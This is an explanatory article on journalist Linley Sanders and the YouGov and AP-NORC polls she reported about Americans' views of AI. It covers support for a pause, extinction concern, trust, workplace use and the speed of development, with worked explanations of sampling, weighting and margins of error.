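# Linley Sanders and the polling of Americans' fears about AI and support for a pause

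## Who Linley Sanders is and how the polls she reports are made

Linley Sanders is an American data journalist who writes about opinion polls. She worked for YouGov, an online polling company, and has reported for the Associated Press (AP), the US news agency, since mid-2023. Most of her stories are about politics, the economy and everyday life, but some are about artificial intelligence. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) is probably the best known of these. Published by the AP on 8 October 2026, it reported that 64% of US adults hold that view. By then, heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and President Donald Trump was resisting one.

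How far anyone should trust a number like 64% depends mostly on how pollsters worded the question, found the respondents and adjusted the results. Sanders may have helped word the question, but other people did the rest, though readers tend to associate the number with the reporter in the byline.

### From YouGov to the Associated Press

YouGov's author page, *Linley Sanders*, describes her as a data journalist who used to work on its US news team. She covered subjects there including Trump's indictment, book bans, Taylor Swift albums and pizza toppings. The last article YouGov lists under her name, dated 29 June 2023, is about a test of how well Americans tell real headlines from fake ones. On 11 July, PBS posted her AP story about Republicans' confidence in vote counts, which is listed on the PBS News author page *Linley Sanders, Associated Press*.

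PBS names Sanders's employer but not her job title. Her colleague Emily Swanson held the title of polling editor in 2019.

### Her name on stories about AI

YouGov credited Sanders as having "contributed" to at least two articles on AI, both from 2023. The credits appear at the end of the articles, and one also names Carl Bialik, whom YouGov's page *Carl Bialik* lists as US politics editor and vice president of data science. The credits don't specify what Sanders did. She may have written a passage, checked figures or helped with the questions.

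Between those two articles, in April 2023, YouGov published an article on AI and human extinction that also covered support for a six-month pause in AI development. Its author is not established, and there are no grounds for attributing it to Sanders. Her author page does not list it, but that page also omits the two articles she contributed to, so the omission only makes it unlikely that she had the main byline. The lack of a contributor credit is stronger evidence against her involvement, since YouGov named its contributors on the other two articles and named none on this one.

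At the AP, Sanders has a full byline on her AI stories. The first page of Fortune's *Linley Sanders* lists fifteen stories from March to October 2026. Three are about AI, and she shares the byline on all three. She is the sole author of some of the others, including stories on taxes and the World Cup. PBS News lists a fourth AI story, on health advice, under her name, but its list does not show co-authors.

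| Date | Subject | Her credit | Where the credit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | ChatGPT and AI-written text | Contributor, with Carl Bialik | YouGov |
| April 2023 | AI and human extinction; a pause | None | YouGov |
| May 2023 | Government regulation of AI | Contributor | YouGov (2023) |
| 14 April 2026 | People who refuse to use AI | Byline, with Matt O'Brien | Fortune |
| 16 April 2026 | AI for health guidance | Byline | PBS News |
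| 27 April 2026 | Students trying to "AI-proof" their careers | Byline, with Jocelyn Gecker | Fortune |
| 8 October 2026 | The speed of AI development | Byline, with Barbara Ortutay | Ortutay and Sanders |

The April 2026 dates are when Fortune and PBS posted the stories. Sanders shares responsibility for the accuracy of stories that carry her byline, but the opinions they report are the respondents'.

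### Who does what in a poll story

YouGov's staff write the questions, pick a sample from the company's own panel, run the survey online and publish the article. In early 2023 they also asked ChatGPT to suggest policies on the tech industry that a survey could put to Americans. Because YouGov handles every step itself, it can revise a poll quickly. When people on social media and in the press criticised the wording and order of its first April 2023 questions on AI, YouGov ran a revised poll the same month.

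The AP and NORC at the University of Chicago, a research organisation, together run the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which conducts the polls. AP-NORC (2026) lists both organisations as funders of its June 2026 survey. Swanson, now the AP's director of public opinion research, oversees the center's polls for the agency. According to her profile, AP-NORC's *Emily Swanson*, the AP's role covers questionnaire design, data analysis and story development. An older profile, Online News Association's *Emily Swanson*, adds that she guides reporters in using survey research. When she became director, the AP announced that she would oversee a polls and surveys team that included one reporter, Hannah Fingerhut, and a data visualisation developer it had yet to hire.

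So the news agency helps choose the questions its reporters later write about. This helps the reporters, who can ask a colleague why a question is worded as it is. It also means that the AP's judgement of what is newsworthy affects which questions are asked. The credits do not show whether Sanders worded any of the AI questions.

NORC does the interviewing. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes a typical survey, for which NORC drew people at random from its standing panel and invited them by email or by a call from one of its interviewers. Of the 1,165 who finished, 1,112 answered on the web and 53 by telephone. They chose English or Spanish and received a small payment.

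The center and the AP then each publish a write-up. For the September 2026 poll on AI, the center published a summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), and the AP published a news story by Ortutay and Sanders the same day. The writers drew on the same answers but chose different figures to report. Labow gave the 31% who approve of Trump's handling of AI, while Ortutay and Sanders gave the 67% who disapprove. The news story also quotes individuals, including a science teacher in Utah who is frustrated with the president and a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job. Their remarks illustrate these opinions but don't add evidence of how many people share them.

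Swanson helped write the polling chapter that was added in 2018 to the AP Stylebook, the agency's manual for journalists. According to AP-NORC, the chapter says that a poll previewing an election result must not be the headline, the lead or the only subject of a story. This rule doesn't cover polls on issues such as AI, and the October 2026 headline was a poll result.

Sanders also reports on surveys from other pollsters. The April 2026 health story drew on a poll by the West Health–Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, so the AP's account of its own role in designing questions does not apply to every poll story with her byline.

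### Opt-in and probability panels

YouGov and NORC each keep a panel, a large pool of people they can survey repeatedly, but people join the two panels in different ways.

YouGov surveys an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. To make its respondents resemble the U.S. population, the company uses sample matching. Its staff first draw a random target sample from the American Community Survey, a very large government survey, with the right mix of gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration. They then send the questionnaire to panel members who resemble the people in that sample, so the respondents themselves are volunteers who were not randomly selected from the population.

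AmeriSpeak, the NORC panel behind the AP-NORC polls, is a probability panel, meaning that NORC recruits its members by random selection and nobody can volunteer to join. NORC picks households from lists of addresses so that each has a known, nonzero chance of selection, then contacts them by mail, by telephone and in person. In 2015 this brought in about 7,000 households from a sample of around 60,000 addresses, and NORC has since added roughly 5,000 a year.

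NORC selects people at random, but most of them do not take part. In the July 2026 survey, the recruitment rate for households was 24.9%, and 29.7% of the panel members NORC then sampled completed the questionnaire. Multiplied together, these give the cumulative response rate of 7.4% that AP-NORC reports. If the other 92.6% think differently about AI in some way that is not related to their age or education, the poll will not reflect the difference. The probability panel starts with a better sample, but it also relies on adjustment afterwards.

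That adjustment, called weighting, counts some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. If young men make up 12% of adults and 8% of a sample, each young man in the sample counts as one and a half people. For its 2023 polls, YouGov weighted by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, 2020 turnout and vote, and party identification. Some of the population shares it weighted to were estimates. YouGov set the Republican share at 28% for its April 2023 poll and at 31% for the poll behind the May article on regulation.

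Weighting corrects only for the traits that the pollster includes. A commenter under *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the researchers Sturgis and Kuha, who reported in 2022 that YouGov's estimate of problem gambling in Britain was far higher than those of firms using probability samples. The likely reason is that people prone to gambling online are also easy to find online, and weighting by age or region doesn't correct for that. Polls about AI could well have a similar problem, though the direction of the error is hard to guess, since people who fear computers may also avoid them. YouGov found in April 2023 that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of people who never used them. It did not weight by AI use, so an online panel with too many AI users would have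 overstated the concern.

### The margin of sampling error

Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the population by luck. The margin of sampling error is the range within which chance in picking the sample is likely to move a result, and pollsters usually state it at 95% confidence: if they drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would land within that distance of the true figure. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the margin is

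1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the fraction of respondents who gave a particular answer, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth. The factor is 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its middle. Pollsters use p = 0.5, which gives the largest margin, and report that margin for the whole poll. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

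The September 2026 poll on AI had 2,140 respondents. With p = 0.5, the formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/2,140) = 0.021, or ±2.1 percentage points. Labow reports ±2.9. The reported margin is larger because weighting and the way NORC draws its sample increase the variance, which is the square of the standard error. The factor by which they increase it is called the design effect, and here it is (2.9/2.1)², or about 1.9. Solving the formula for n with a margin of ±2.9 gives about 1,140, so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people.

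Weighting makes a poll's estimates less precise, because when one respondent counts for three people, any oddity in that person's views also counts three times. A standard approximation puts the design effect from weighting at n × Σw² / (Σw)², where w is each person's weight. If half of a sample has weight 1 and the other half weight 3, the result is 1.25, and 2,140 interviews give only as much precision as 1,712 equally weighted ones. Very uneven weights reduce precision further, as does sampling people in clusters, because neighbours tend to resemble each other.

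The same arithmetic works for another survey on the panel. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Omnibus Project Report* lists 1,144 interviews, a design effect of 1.81 and a margin of 3.9 points. The simple formula gives 2.9 points for that many people, and multiplying by √1.81 raises it to 3.9. More interviews do not always reduce the margin much. AP-NORC's June 2026 poll had 900 more respondents than September's, 3,040 in all, but its margin of ±2.8 points was only a tenth of a point smaller. Democrats and people who lean Democratic made up 56% of the June interviews, probably well above their share of adults, so the weights had to scale them down.

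Margins of error are wider for subgroups than for the full sample. In that June poll they were ±4.1 points for Democrats and ±4.6 for Republicans, which gives the gap between the two groups a margin of about ±6. If September's margins were similar, the 22-point gap in Labow between Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) who think AI is developing too fast is far too large to be due to chance. The same poll found that 23% trust the Democratic Party more on AI and 21% the Republican Party. With an effective sample of 1,140, the difference between those two answers has a margin of nearly 4 points, so a 2-point difference is too small to establish a lead for either party.

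YouGov also reports a margin of error, about 3 or 4 points for its 2023 polls of 1,000 to 1,500 people. This margin means less than it would for a random sample, because nobody knows what chance a given American had of being in an opt-in panel. NORC, which sells surveys based on random selection, notes that there is "no statistically agreed upon approach" to estimating variance for opt-in samples (2025). Pollsters usually treat the matched and weighted sample as if it were random, and how well this works depends on how good the matching is.

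Neither kind of margin covers errors caused by leading questions, misunderstood words or people refusing to take part. Marquette Law School (2026), a university pollster, warns that sampling error is only one of many possible sources of error. A larger sample doesn't fix these other errors. The first of YouGov's April 2023 polls on AI reached 20,810 adults, for which the simple formula gives a margin of ±0.7 points. But if people who join online panels worry about AI more or less than other adults do, surveying more of them doesn't correct the difference.

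## The 2023 YouGov polls on a pause, human extinction and regulation

YouGov polled 20,810 adults while an open letter on AI was in the news. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, had published the letter in late March 2023. It called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months. More than 1,000 people had signed it by the time of the poll.

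### The poll of 3 April 2023

In the first of three questions, YouGov asked how likely AI is to become more intelligent than people. According to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group AI Impacts updated until early 2024, 6% of respondents thought AI was already more intelligent and 57% thought it would probably become so eventually.

YouGov (2023) began the second question by telling respondents about the letter, saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause on certain large-scale AI systems because of fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In all, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly, 28% somewhat), 13% opposed one (9% somewhat, 4% strongly) and 18% were not sure.

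In the last question, YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat), 40% were not very or not at all concerned, and 13% were not sure.

Critics on social media soon pointed out that the pause question mentioned a thousand leaders who wanted a pause and nobody who opposed one. People who know little about a subject may well go along with the only experts they have heard about. The extinction-concern question had a related problem, since respondents had read about "profound risks" to humanity just before answering it. Its wording also implied that extinction by AI was a real possibility, and people who thought it was impossible could say so only by choosing "not at all concerned".

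A commenter under *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* argues that the question is ambiguous about what "concerned" means and that its wording probably biases the results. Some people may factor in how likely they think extinction is, while others may report only how bad it would be and could honestly answer "very concerned" even if they think it extremely unlikely.

The pause question is also vaguer than the letter. "Some kinds of AI development" could mean training the largest models, but also building autonomous weapons or making deepfakes. So the 69% includes people who might not support what the letter proposed.

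### The revised poll

YouGov ran its second poll on 7–11 April, with 1,000 adult citizens. It left out the question about AI becoming more intelligent than people, and asked about a pause after the questions on extinction rather than before them. The survey first asked how likely the end of humanity was within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, and how concerned people were about it. It then asked how likely each of nine possible causes, including AI, was to end humanity. For each cause, only people who had not answered "impossible" were asked how concerned they were.

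The result for AI hardly changed. YouGov reported that 18% of citizens were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total, while 10% thought it was impossible for AI to end the human race. Those percentages are of the whole sample. Among the roughly 90% who did not think this was impossible, about 51% were concerned.

This is good evidence that the earlier mention of "profound risks" did not produce most of the concern, but it doesn't show that the order of the questions had no effect. YouGov made several changes at once, and their effects could have offset each other. For example, removing the letter may have lowered concern about AI, while asking several questions about the end of humanity may have raised it. To separate these effects, YouGov would have had to assign different versions of the survey at random, as it did for the pause question.

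The list of nine causes gives some idea of how much 46% is.

| Possible cause of human extinction | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| Artificial intelligence | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

AI came fifth among the nine possible causes of human extinction. Some people seem willing to express concern about almost anything a pollster names. A quarter of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, the lowest-ranked cause, and one in ten were concerned about all nine.

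When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned, but 83% were at least somewhat concerned about one or more of the nine causes it named. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried that nuclear war will end humanity ought to be worried about humanity ending. YouGov described this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it. That fallacy is about probability rather than concern, but the inconsistency is similar. The 46% figure for AI is therefore partly a result of YouGov mentioning AI.

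Concern also differed from perceived likelihood. About 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, which ranked it seventh of the nine possible causes. An act of God ranked third for likelihood, at 62%, but sixth for concern, perhaps because believers who expect the world to end that way are less troubled by it.

Adults under 30 were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%). This doesn't show that young people have a particular fear of AI, because the gap was about the same for extinction in general (62% against 29%), and YouGov found gaps of similar size for climate change, asteroids and aliens. There was no difference by age on nuclear weapons and world war.

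A later poll shows how much the question format matters. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had people choose up to three most likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 2% for alien invasion. AI was fifth again, although the list was different. Limiting people to three choices leaves out of AI's total those who are mildly concerned about everything, but also those who take AI seriously and rank three other threats above it.

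### Testing the wording of the pause question

To address the complaint about its pause question, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings at the end of the April survey. The plain version asked only about support for "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The original version described the letter first, as it had on 3 April. The balanced version described the letter too, but added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and endangered research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

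| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57% | 22% |
| Original | 61% | 19% |
| Balanced | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the wordings it tested. That may be true, but the test was too small to show it.

YouGov's article does not give the number of people who saw each wording. If it divided the sample equally, each group had about 333. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is

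1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

For the plain and original wordings, p₁ is 0.57, p₂ is 0.61, and n₁ and n₂ are both 333, which gives a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points. The observed difference was 4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from the letter lowering support by about 3.5 points to raising it by about 11.5.

Weighting widens the margin of error on the difference. In a poll that YouGov ran that June, the weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.627, which implies a design effect of 1 + 0.627², or about 1.4. If the April weights were similar, the margin would be nearly 9 points. Even without weighting, the true effect would have to be about 11 points for a test of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. YouGov would probably have missed an effect of 5 points, which would matter to anyone quoting the poll.

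The first poll would have suited this experiment much better. Splitting its 20,810 respondents into three groups would give about 6,900 people in each, and a margin of error of only 1.6 points, before weighting, on the difference between any two.

The critics were right that the question was poorly designed, but the experiment shows that its one-sided introduction did not create the majority for a pause. Among the 333 people on YouGov's panel whose question did not mention the letter from technology leaders, supporters still outnumbered opponents by 35 points, far more than chance could explain.

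The balanced wording was also not fully balanced, because it attributed the case for a pause to more than 1,000 leaders and the case against to unnamed "critics". The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) gave respondents arguments from both sides in its own poll that month and found lower support, with 51% in favour and 25% opposed. Everyone in YouGov's experiment, including those who saw the plain wording, had just answered a series of questions about how humanity might end.

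### The fall from 69% to 61%

With the original wording, support fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% a few days later, and opposition rose from 13% to 19%. The 8-point fall in support is twice as large as the biggest difference between the three wordings.

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two polls. The margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, or 6 with weighting like June's, and nearly all of it comes from the second sample because the first was so large.

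The change in population cannot explain the difference between the two polls either. The first poll covered all adults and the second only citizens, but fewer than one in ten US adults are non-citizens. Even if all of them supported a pause, support among citizens in the first poll would have been about 66%.

YouGov noted that it had run the first poll shortly after the letter came out. Interest in the letter may have faded by the second poll, but that began only four days after the first. The questions asked before the one about a pause seem a more plausible cause. Respondents on 3 April had just been thinking about machines overtaking human intelligence. Those in the second poll had just considered nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, which may have made a pause in AI research seem less urgent. The samples may also have differed, since the first poll asked three questions in a single day,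 while the second was longer and ran for five days. The published results don't show which of these explanations is right.

The highest support YouGov recorded for a pause was 69%, and its other results were all between 56% and 61%. A single number from that lower range would represent YouGov's results better.

### The May 2023 poll on regulation

In mid-May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged senators to regulate AI. On 20–23 May, YouGov asked 1,500 adult citizens about regulation in its regular poll for *The Economist*. The poll's write-up credits Linley Sanders as a contributor.

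Nearly three-quarters of respondents wanted the government to regulate AI. AI Impacts reports that 35% wanted heavy regulation and 37% wanted some. Another 8% wanted none, and YouGov reported that 20% were not sure. Support for regulation was 79% among Democrats and 73% among Republicans. Both figures are above the overall share, so support must have been lower among independents.

The middle option, "somewhat regulated", could have appealed both to people who thought existing consumer and copyright law was enough and to people who wanted a new federal agency. The 35% who wanted heavy regulation is a safer measure of demand for new regulation. Neither figure is strong evidence about support for a pause, because a government can regulate an industry without stopping it.

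In the same poll, more people thought AI tools that write text, such as ChatGPT, would be bad for society (34%) than good (19%). Among the roughly one quarter of respondents who used AI tools at least somewhat often, 52% said good and 11% said bad. These figures imply that about 8% of everyone else said good and about 42% said bad.

In the April poll, however, frequent users were much more likely than people who never used AI to be concerned about it ending humanity. People can like ChatGPT and still worry about what more powerful systems might do, but age may explain much of the pattern. In May, 43% of adults under 45 used AI tools at least somewhat often, compared with 8% of older adults, and younger people are more concerned about most possible causes of extinction. YouGov did not publish figures comparing users and non-users of the same age.

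The share of people under 45 who thought text tools would benefit society had risen by 10 points since January.

### Later repeats, 2023 to 2026

YouGov asked the plain version of the pause question again on 1–5 June 2023. In its *Views on AI* (2023), 56% of 2,000 citizens supported a pause and 20% opposed one. In the published results, the question comes right after one on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 55% agreed that it should. That order may have raised support for a pause a little, though the result is almost the same as in April.

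YouGov (2023) asked the question again in August, in one of two polls on AI it ran that month with 1,000 citizens each. AI Impacts lists 58% in support and 19% opposed. Its entry for the April poll differs from YouGov's own figures by a point, so the August numbers may be slightly off too. Overall support had barely changed since April, but strong support rose from 30% in June to 36% in August, slightly more than chance would easily explain.

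The results YouGov published from its AI polls of March 2024, March 2025 and spring 2026 include no question about a pause. YouGov's evidence on a six-month pause therefore comes from less than five months of 2023.

YouGov has asked the extinction-concern question over a longer period, though not always in the same way. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked it of all adults in a one-day poll, as on 3 April. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sampled only citizens and used "artificial intelligence (AI)" instead of "AI" in the question. The March 2025 poll, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the spring 2026 poll, YouGov's *AI* (2026), list it after questions about fifteen other possible harms, such as deepfakes and job losses. None of these later polls appears to have used the "impossible" screen. The June 2025 figure is from YouGov (2025), and the late 2024 figure is from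 MarketingProfs, a marketing publication that reported on YouGov's survey.

| Dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens, with "impossible" screen | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 citizens | 39% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 37% |
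| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% |

Concern fell by about 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered. Most of the later polls have margins of error of about 4 points, so a change between two of them has a margin of about 5.5 points. The 8-point rise from March 2025 to spring 2026 exceeds that margin. The 6-point rise from March to June 2025 is borderline, and the changes from one poll to the next in 2024 are too small to mean much individually.

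General opinion of AI changed in a similar way. The share of people who expected AI to affect society negatively was 42% in March 2024, 34% that December, 47% in June 2025 and 46% in spring 2026. So the extinction-concern question may partly measure how people feel about AI in general. Support for more regulation also rose, from 67% in March 2024 to 75% in spring 2026.

The share of Americans who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or was likely to be eventually, fell from 63% in April 2023 to 54% three years later, despite very fast progress in AI. So a growing belief in superhuman AI probably didn't bring concern about extinction back to its 2023 level.

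By then YouGov was also asking about the speed of AI development. In *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*, Çelebi (2026) reported on a May 2026 poll for *The Economist*. Sanders and her AP colleagues reported a similar result from a probability panel that autumn.

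## Her Associated Press reporting on AI, 2024 to 2026

Sanders's AP stories on AI from 2024 to the spring of 2026 covered practical matters, such as whether people believe chatbots' answers and whether they use AI at work. The October 2026 story covered the speed of AI development and human control over AI, which are closer to the subjects of YouGov's 2023 polls.

### AI and the 2024 election

AP-NORC had asked about AI and elections before Sanders reported on the subject. In October 2023, the center and the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy interviewed 1,017 adults. According to AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), 54% had not read or heard much about AI, and 30% had used a chatbot or image generator. Only 14% thought they were even somewhat likely to use AI for information about the 2024 presidential election, and 58% were concerned that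 it would spread more false information. People more familiar with AI tools were more likely to expect this (66% against 51%), so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the concern.

Swenson and Sanders (2024), in *Most Americans don't trust AI, chatbots or search results*, reported on a later poll that AP-NORC ran with USAFacts, an organisation that publishes government data. The center interviewed 1,019 adults from 29 July to 8 August 2024, with a margin of error of ±4.0 points. About two-thirds were not very or not at all confident that AI tools give reliable, factual information. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) lists the exact 2024 figures beside those from 2026. In the 2024 poll, 38% were not very confident, 26% not at all confident, 30% somewhat confident, and 5% very or extremely confident.

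AP-NORC's wording was a little clumsy, asking how confident people were that "information from artificial intelligence, chatbots or search results, is reliable and factual". This presumably meant chatbots and search results that use AI, but some people may also have thought of ordinary search results. The ambiguity probably made little difference. When AP-NORC asked only about "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Bing Chat" in October 2023, 61% were not confident.

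ABC News ran the same story as *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. Both that headline and Fortune's mention elections, but the question behind the two-thirds figure did not. In the same poll, 70% had little or no trust in AI chatbots to provide accurate information about the outcome of the election. That result supports the headlines better, but Swenson and Sanders did not report it.

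About 4 in 10 respondents thought AI would make it harder to find factual information about the election, and 16% thought it would make it easier. Another 4 in 10 expected neither. Swenson and Sanders describe these people as unsure, although expecting no difference is a definite opinion.

Their story opens with Jim Duggan, a 68-year-old conservative in Alabama who uses ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never trust it on the election. Griffin Ryan, a 21-year-old student and a Democrat, noticed that users can push AI tools into giving the answers they want, though deepfakes worried him more. Bevellie Harris, 71, preferred the official voter pamphlet. Duggan's case usefully shows how someone can rely on a tool for one purpose and distrust it for another. But Swenson and Sanders quote nobody who used AI for election information, so readers don't learn why that minority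 did. They also don't mention whether the three people they quote took part in the poll.

### AI in daily life and at work

In July 2025 AP-NORC asked 1,437 adults how they used AI, with a margin of error of ±3.6 points. The news outlets Cheddar and Newsday published the AP's story on this poll without a byline, so there is no basis for crediting it to Sanders.

Searching for information was the most common of the eight uses in the poll. Overall, 60% of adults used AI for this at least some of the time, including 74% of those under 30. About 4 in 10 adults had used it for work tasks, and about as many had used it to come up with ideas. The age gap was particularly large for ideas, with about 6 in 10 adults under 30 having used AI this way, compared with about 2 in 10 of those aged 60 or older. Companionship was the least common use, tried by just under 2 in 10 adults overall and about a quarter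 of those under 30.

The figure for searching may be too low, because people don't always notice when they are using AI. Google had been putting AI-written answers at the top of its search results for more than a year.

Among AI users under 30, 28% used it to search for information at least several times a day and another 11% did so about once a day, according to AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption*. The shares of all young adults are lower because some don't use AI.

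The people interviewed for the AP's story also trust AI for only some tasks. Courtney Thayer, a 34-year-old audiologist in Iowa, uses ChatGPT to plan meals but avoids it for medical advice because she has seen chatbots invent facts about subjects she spent years studying. Sanaa Wilson, a freelance data scientist, uses AI heavily for coding but scrolls past Google's AI summaries when she wants news.

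Sanders and Matt O'Brien, another AP reporter, wrote two stories in early 2026 based on Gallup's surveys of workers. Like AP-NORC, Gallup uses a probability panel, but these surveys cover only employed adults, so the results are not comparable with AP-NORC's figures for all adults.

O'Brien and Sanders (2026) reported on 25 January that 12% of workers used AI daily in their jobs, based on a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 workers the previous autumn. In the version published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), roughly a quarter used AI at least a few times a week and nearly half at least a few times a year. When Gallup first asked in 2023, 21% used it at least occasionally.

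For *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll*, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) interviewed people with very different attitudes toward AI. Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old Home Depot employee, had taken to using an AI assistant at work. The Rev. Michael Bingham, a Methodist pastor in Florida, got "gibberish" from a chatbot when he asked about a medieval theologian, and he would never let a "soulless" machine help with his sermons.

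The April story, *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), drew on Gallup's 4–19 February 2026 survey of 23,717 workers, which had a margin of error of ±0.9 points. About 3 in 10 workers used AI at least a few times a week, about 2 in 10 used it less often, and about half used it once a year or never.

About 4 in 10 workers said their organisation had adopted AI tools. Two-thirds of that group thought AI had improved their own productivity at least somewhat, though Gallup did not measure their output. About 7 in 10 leaders who used AI thought it had made them more efficient, compared with just over half of other employees who used it.

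Gallup asked workers who had AI available why they didn't use it. The most common answer, at 46%, was that they preferred to keep working as they do now. About 4 in 10 had ethical objections, and similar shares were concerned about data privacy or did not believe AI could help with their work. About a quarter had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful. People could evidently give more than one reason.

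Fortune ran this story under a headline about "AI resisters who smell their own extinction", but all three workers in it use AI. Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia, regularly uses AI to find health care resources for his patients and expects it to replace him. Elizabeth Bloch, a lawyer in Louisiana, drafts diplomatic emails with ChatGPT but has found that AI makes things up in legal research. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI weekly but prefers to make her own PowerPoint slides.

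In the same survey, 18% of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that they would lose their current job to new technology within five years, up from 15% in 2025. With samples this large, the rise is probably not due to chance. At companies that had adopted AI, the figure was 23%. Gallup asked about "new technology, automation, robots or AI", so some workers may have been thinking of warehouse robots rather than chatbots.

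O'Brien and Sanders compared this with a March 2026 Fox News poll, in which about 6 in 10 registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next five years, but about 7 in 10 employed voters were not very or not at all concerned about AI eliminating their own job. Questions about jobs in general will therefore draw much more pessimistic answers than questions about people's own jobs.

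Besides the story on health guidance, Sanders wrote one other AI story that April, with Jocelyn Gecker. Its headline on Fortune's list of Sanders's stories describes a 20-year-old who changed her major to marketing to "AI-proof" her career. The student's decision is an example of how worries about AI can affect what people study, but it doesn't show how common this is.

### The speed of AI and human control

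AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 for the poll that Sanders reported with Barbara Ortutay. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Adults under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or older.

Majorities in both parties chose "too fast" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), though Ortutay and Sanders rounded the Republican figure to "about half". This is reasonable, since the margin of error for Republicans was probably between 4 and 5 points and the true figure could be 50%, but it makes Republicans look more evenly divided than the poll found.

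Neither write-up gives the full wording of the question, and neither mentions a question about a pause or any other way of slowing AI down. Labow says the question was about AI technology in the US, a detail missing from the AP's story. Some people may have answered with American companies in mind, and others with AI in general.

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

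Republicans and Democrats differed little on human control, workers or innovation. Republicans put more weight on the economy and competing with China, while Democrats put more on the environment.

The 8 in 10 figure shows that people want human control, but not how likely they think humans are to lose it. Hardly anyone has a reason to call human control unimportant, and people could rate every aim as very important. The gap of about 30 points between human control and innovation is more informative, because people rated both on the same scale.

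The AP's story mentions growing concern that powerful AI could escape human control and harm people, but this is the reporters' account of the public debate, not a finding of the poll. Among the people they interviewed, the Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch brought up the film *The Terminator*, but his main concern was jobs. Stephanie Stewart, the science teacher in Utah, regularly uses AI to create assignments and worries about its effects on children. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, thought AI could make people lazy but was not bothered by how fast it is developing.

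The 67% disapproval of Trump's handling of AI may have little to do with AI. Fortune lists a June 2026 story by Sanders and Amelia Thomson-DeVeaux whose headline gives 65% disapproval of his overall job performance. People who know little about his AI policy may have answered based on their opinion of him.

His unpopularity on the issue hadn't given the Democrats a clear advantage. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Among people who identify with a party, only about half chose their own party, and roughly 3 in 10 trusted neither.

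### Changes in public use and trust

Between 2024 and 2026, Sanders's AI stories moved from election information to work and careers, and then to government policy. This shift reflects what the AP covered and doesn't show that the public's worries moved in the same order. AP-NORC did not ask about the speed of AI in the 2024 poll she reported, so her stories can't show whether more people now think AI is moving too fast.

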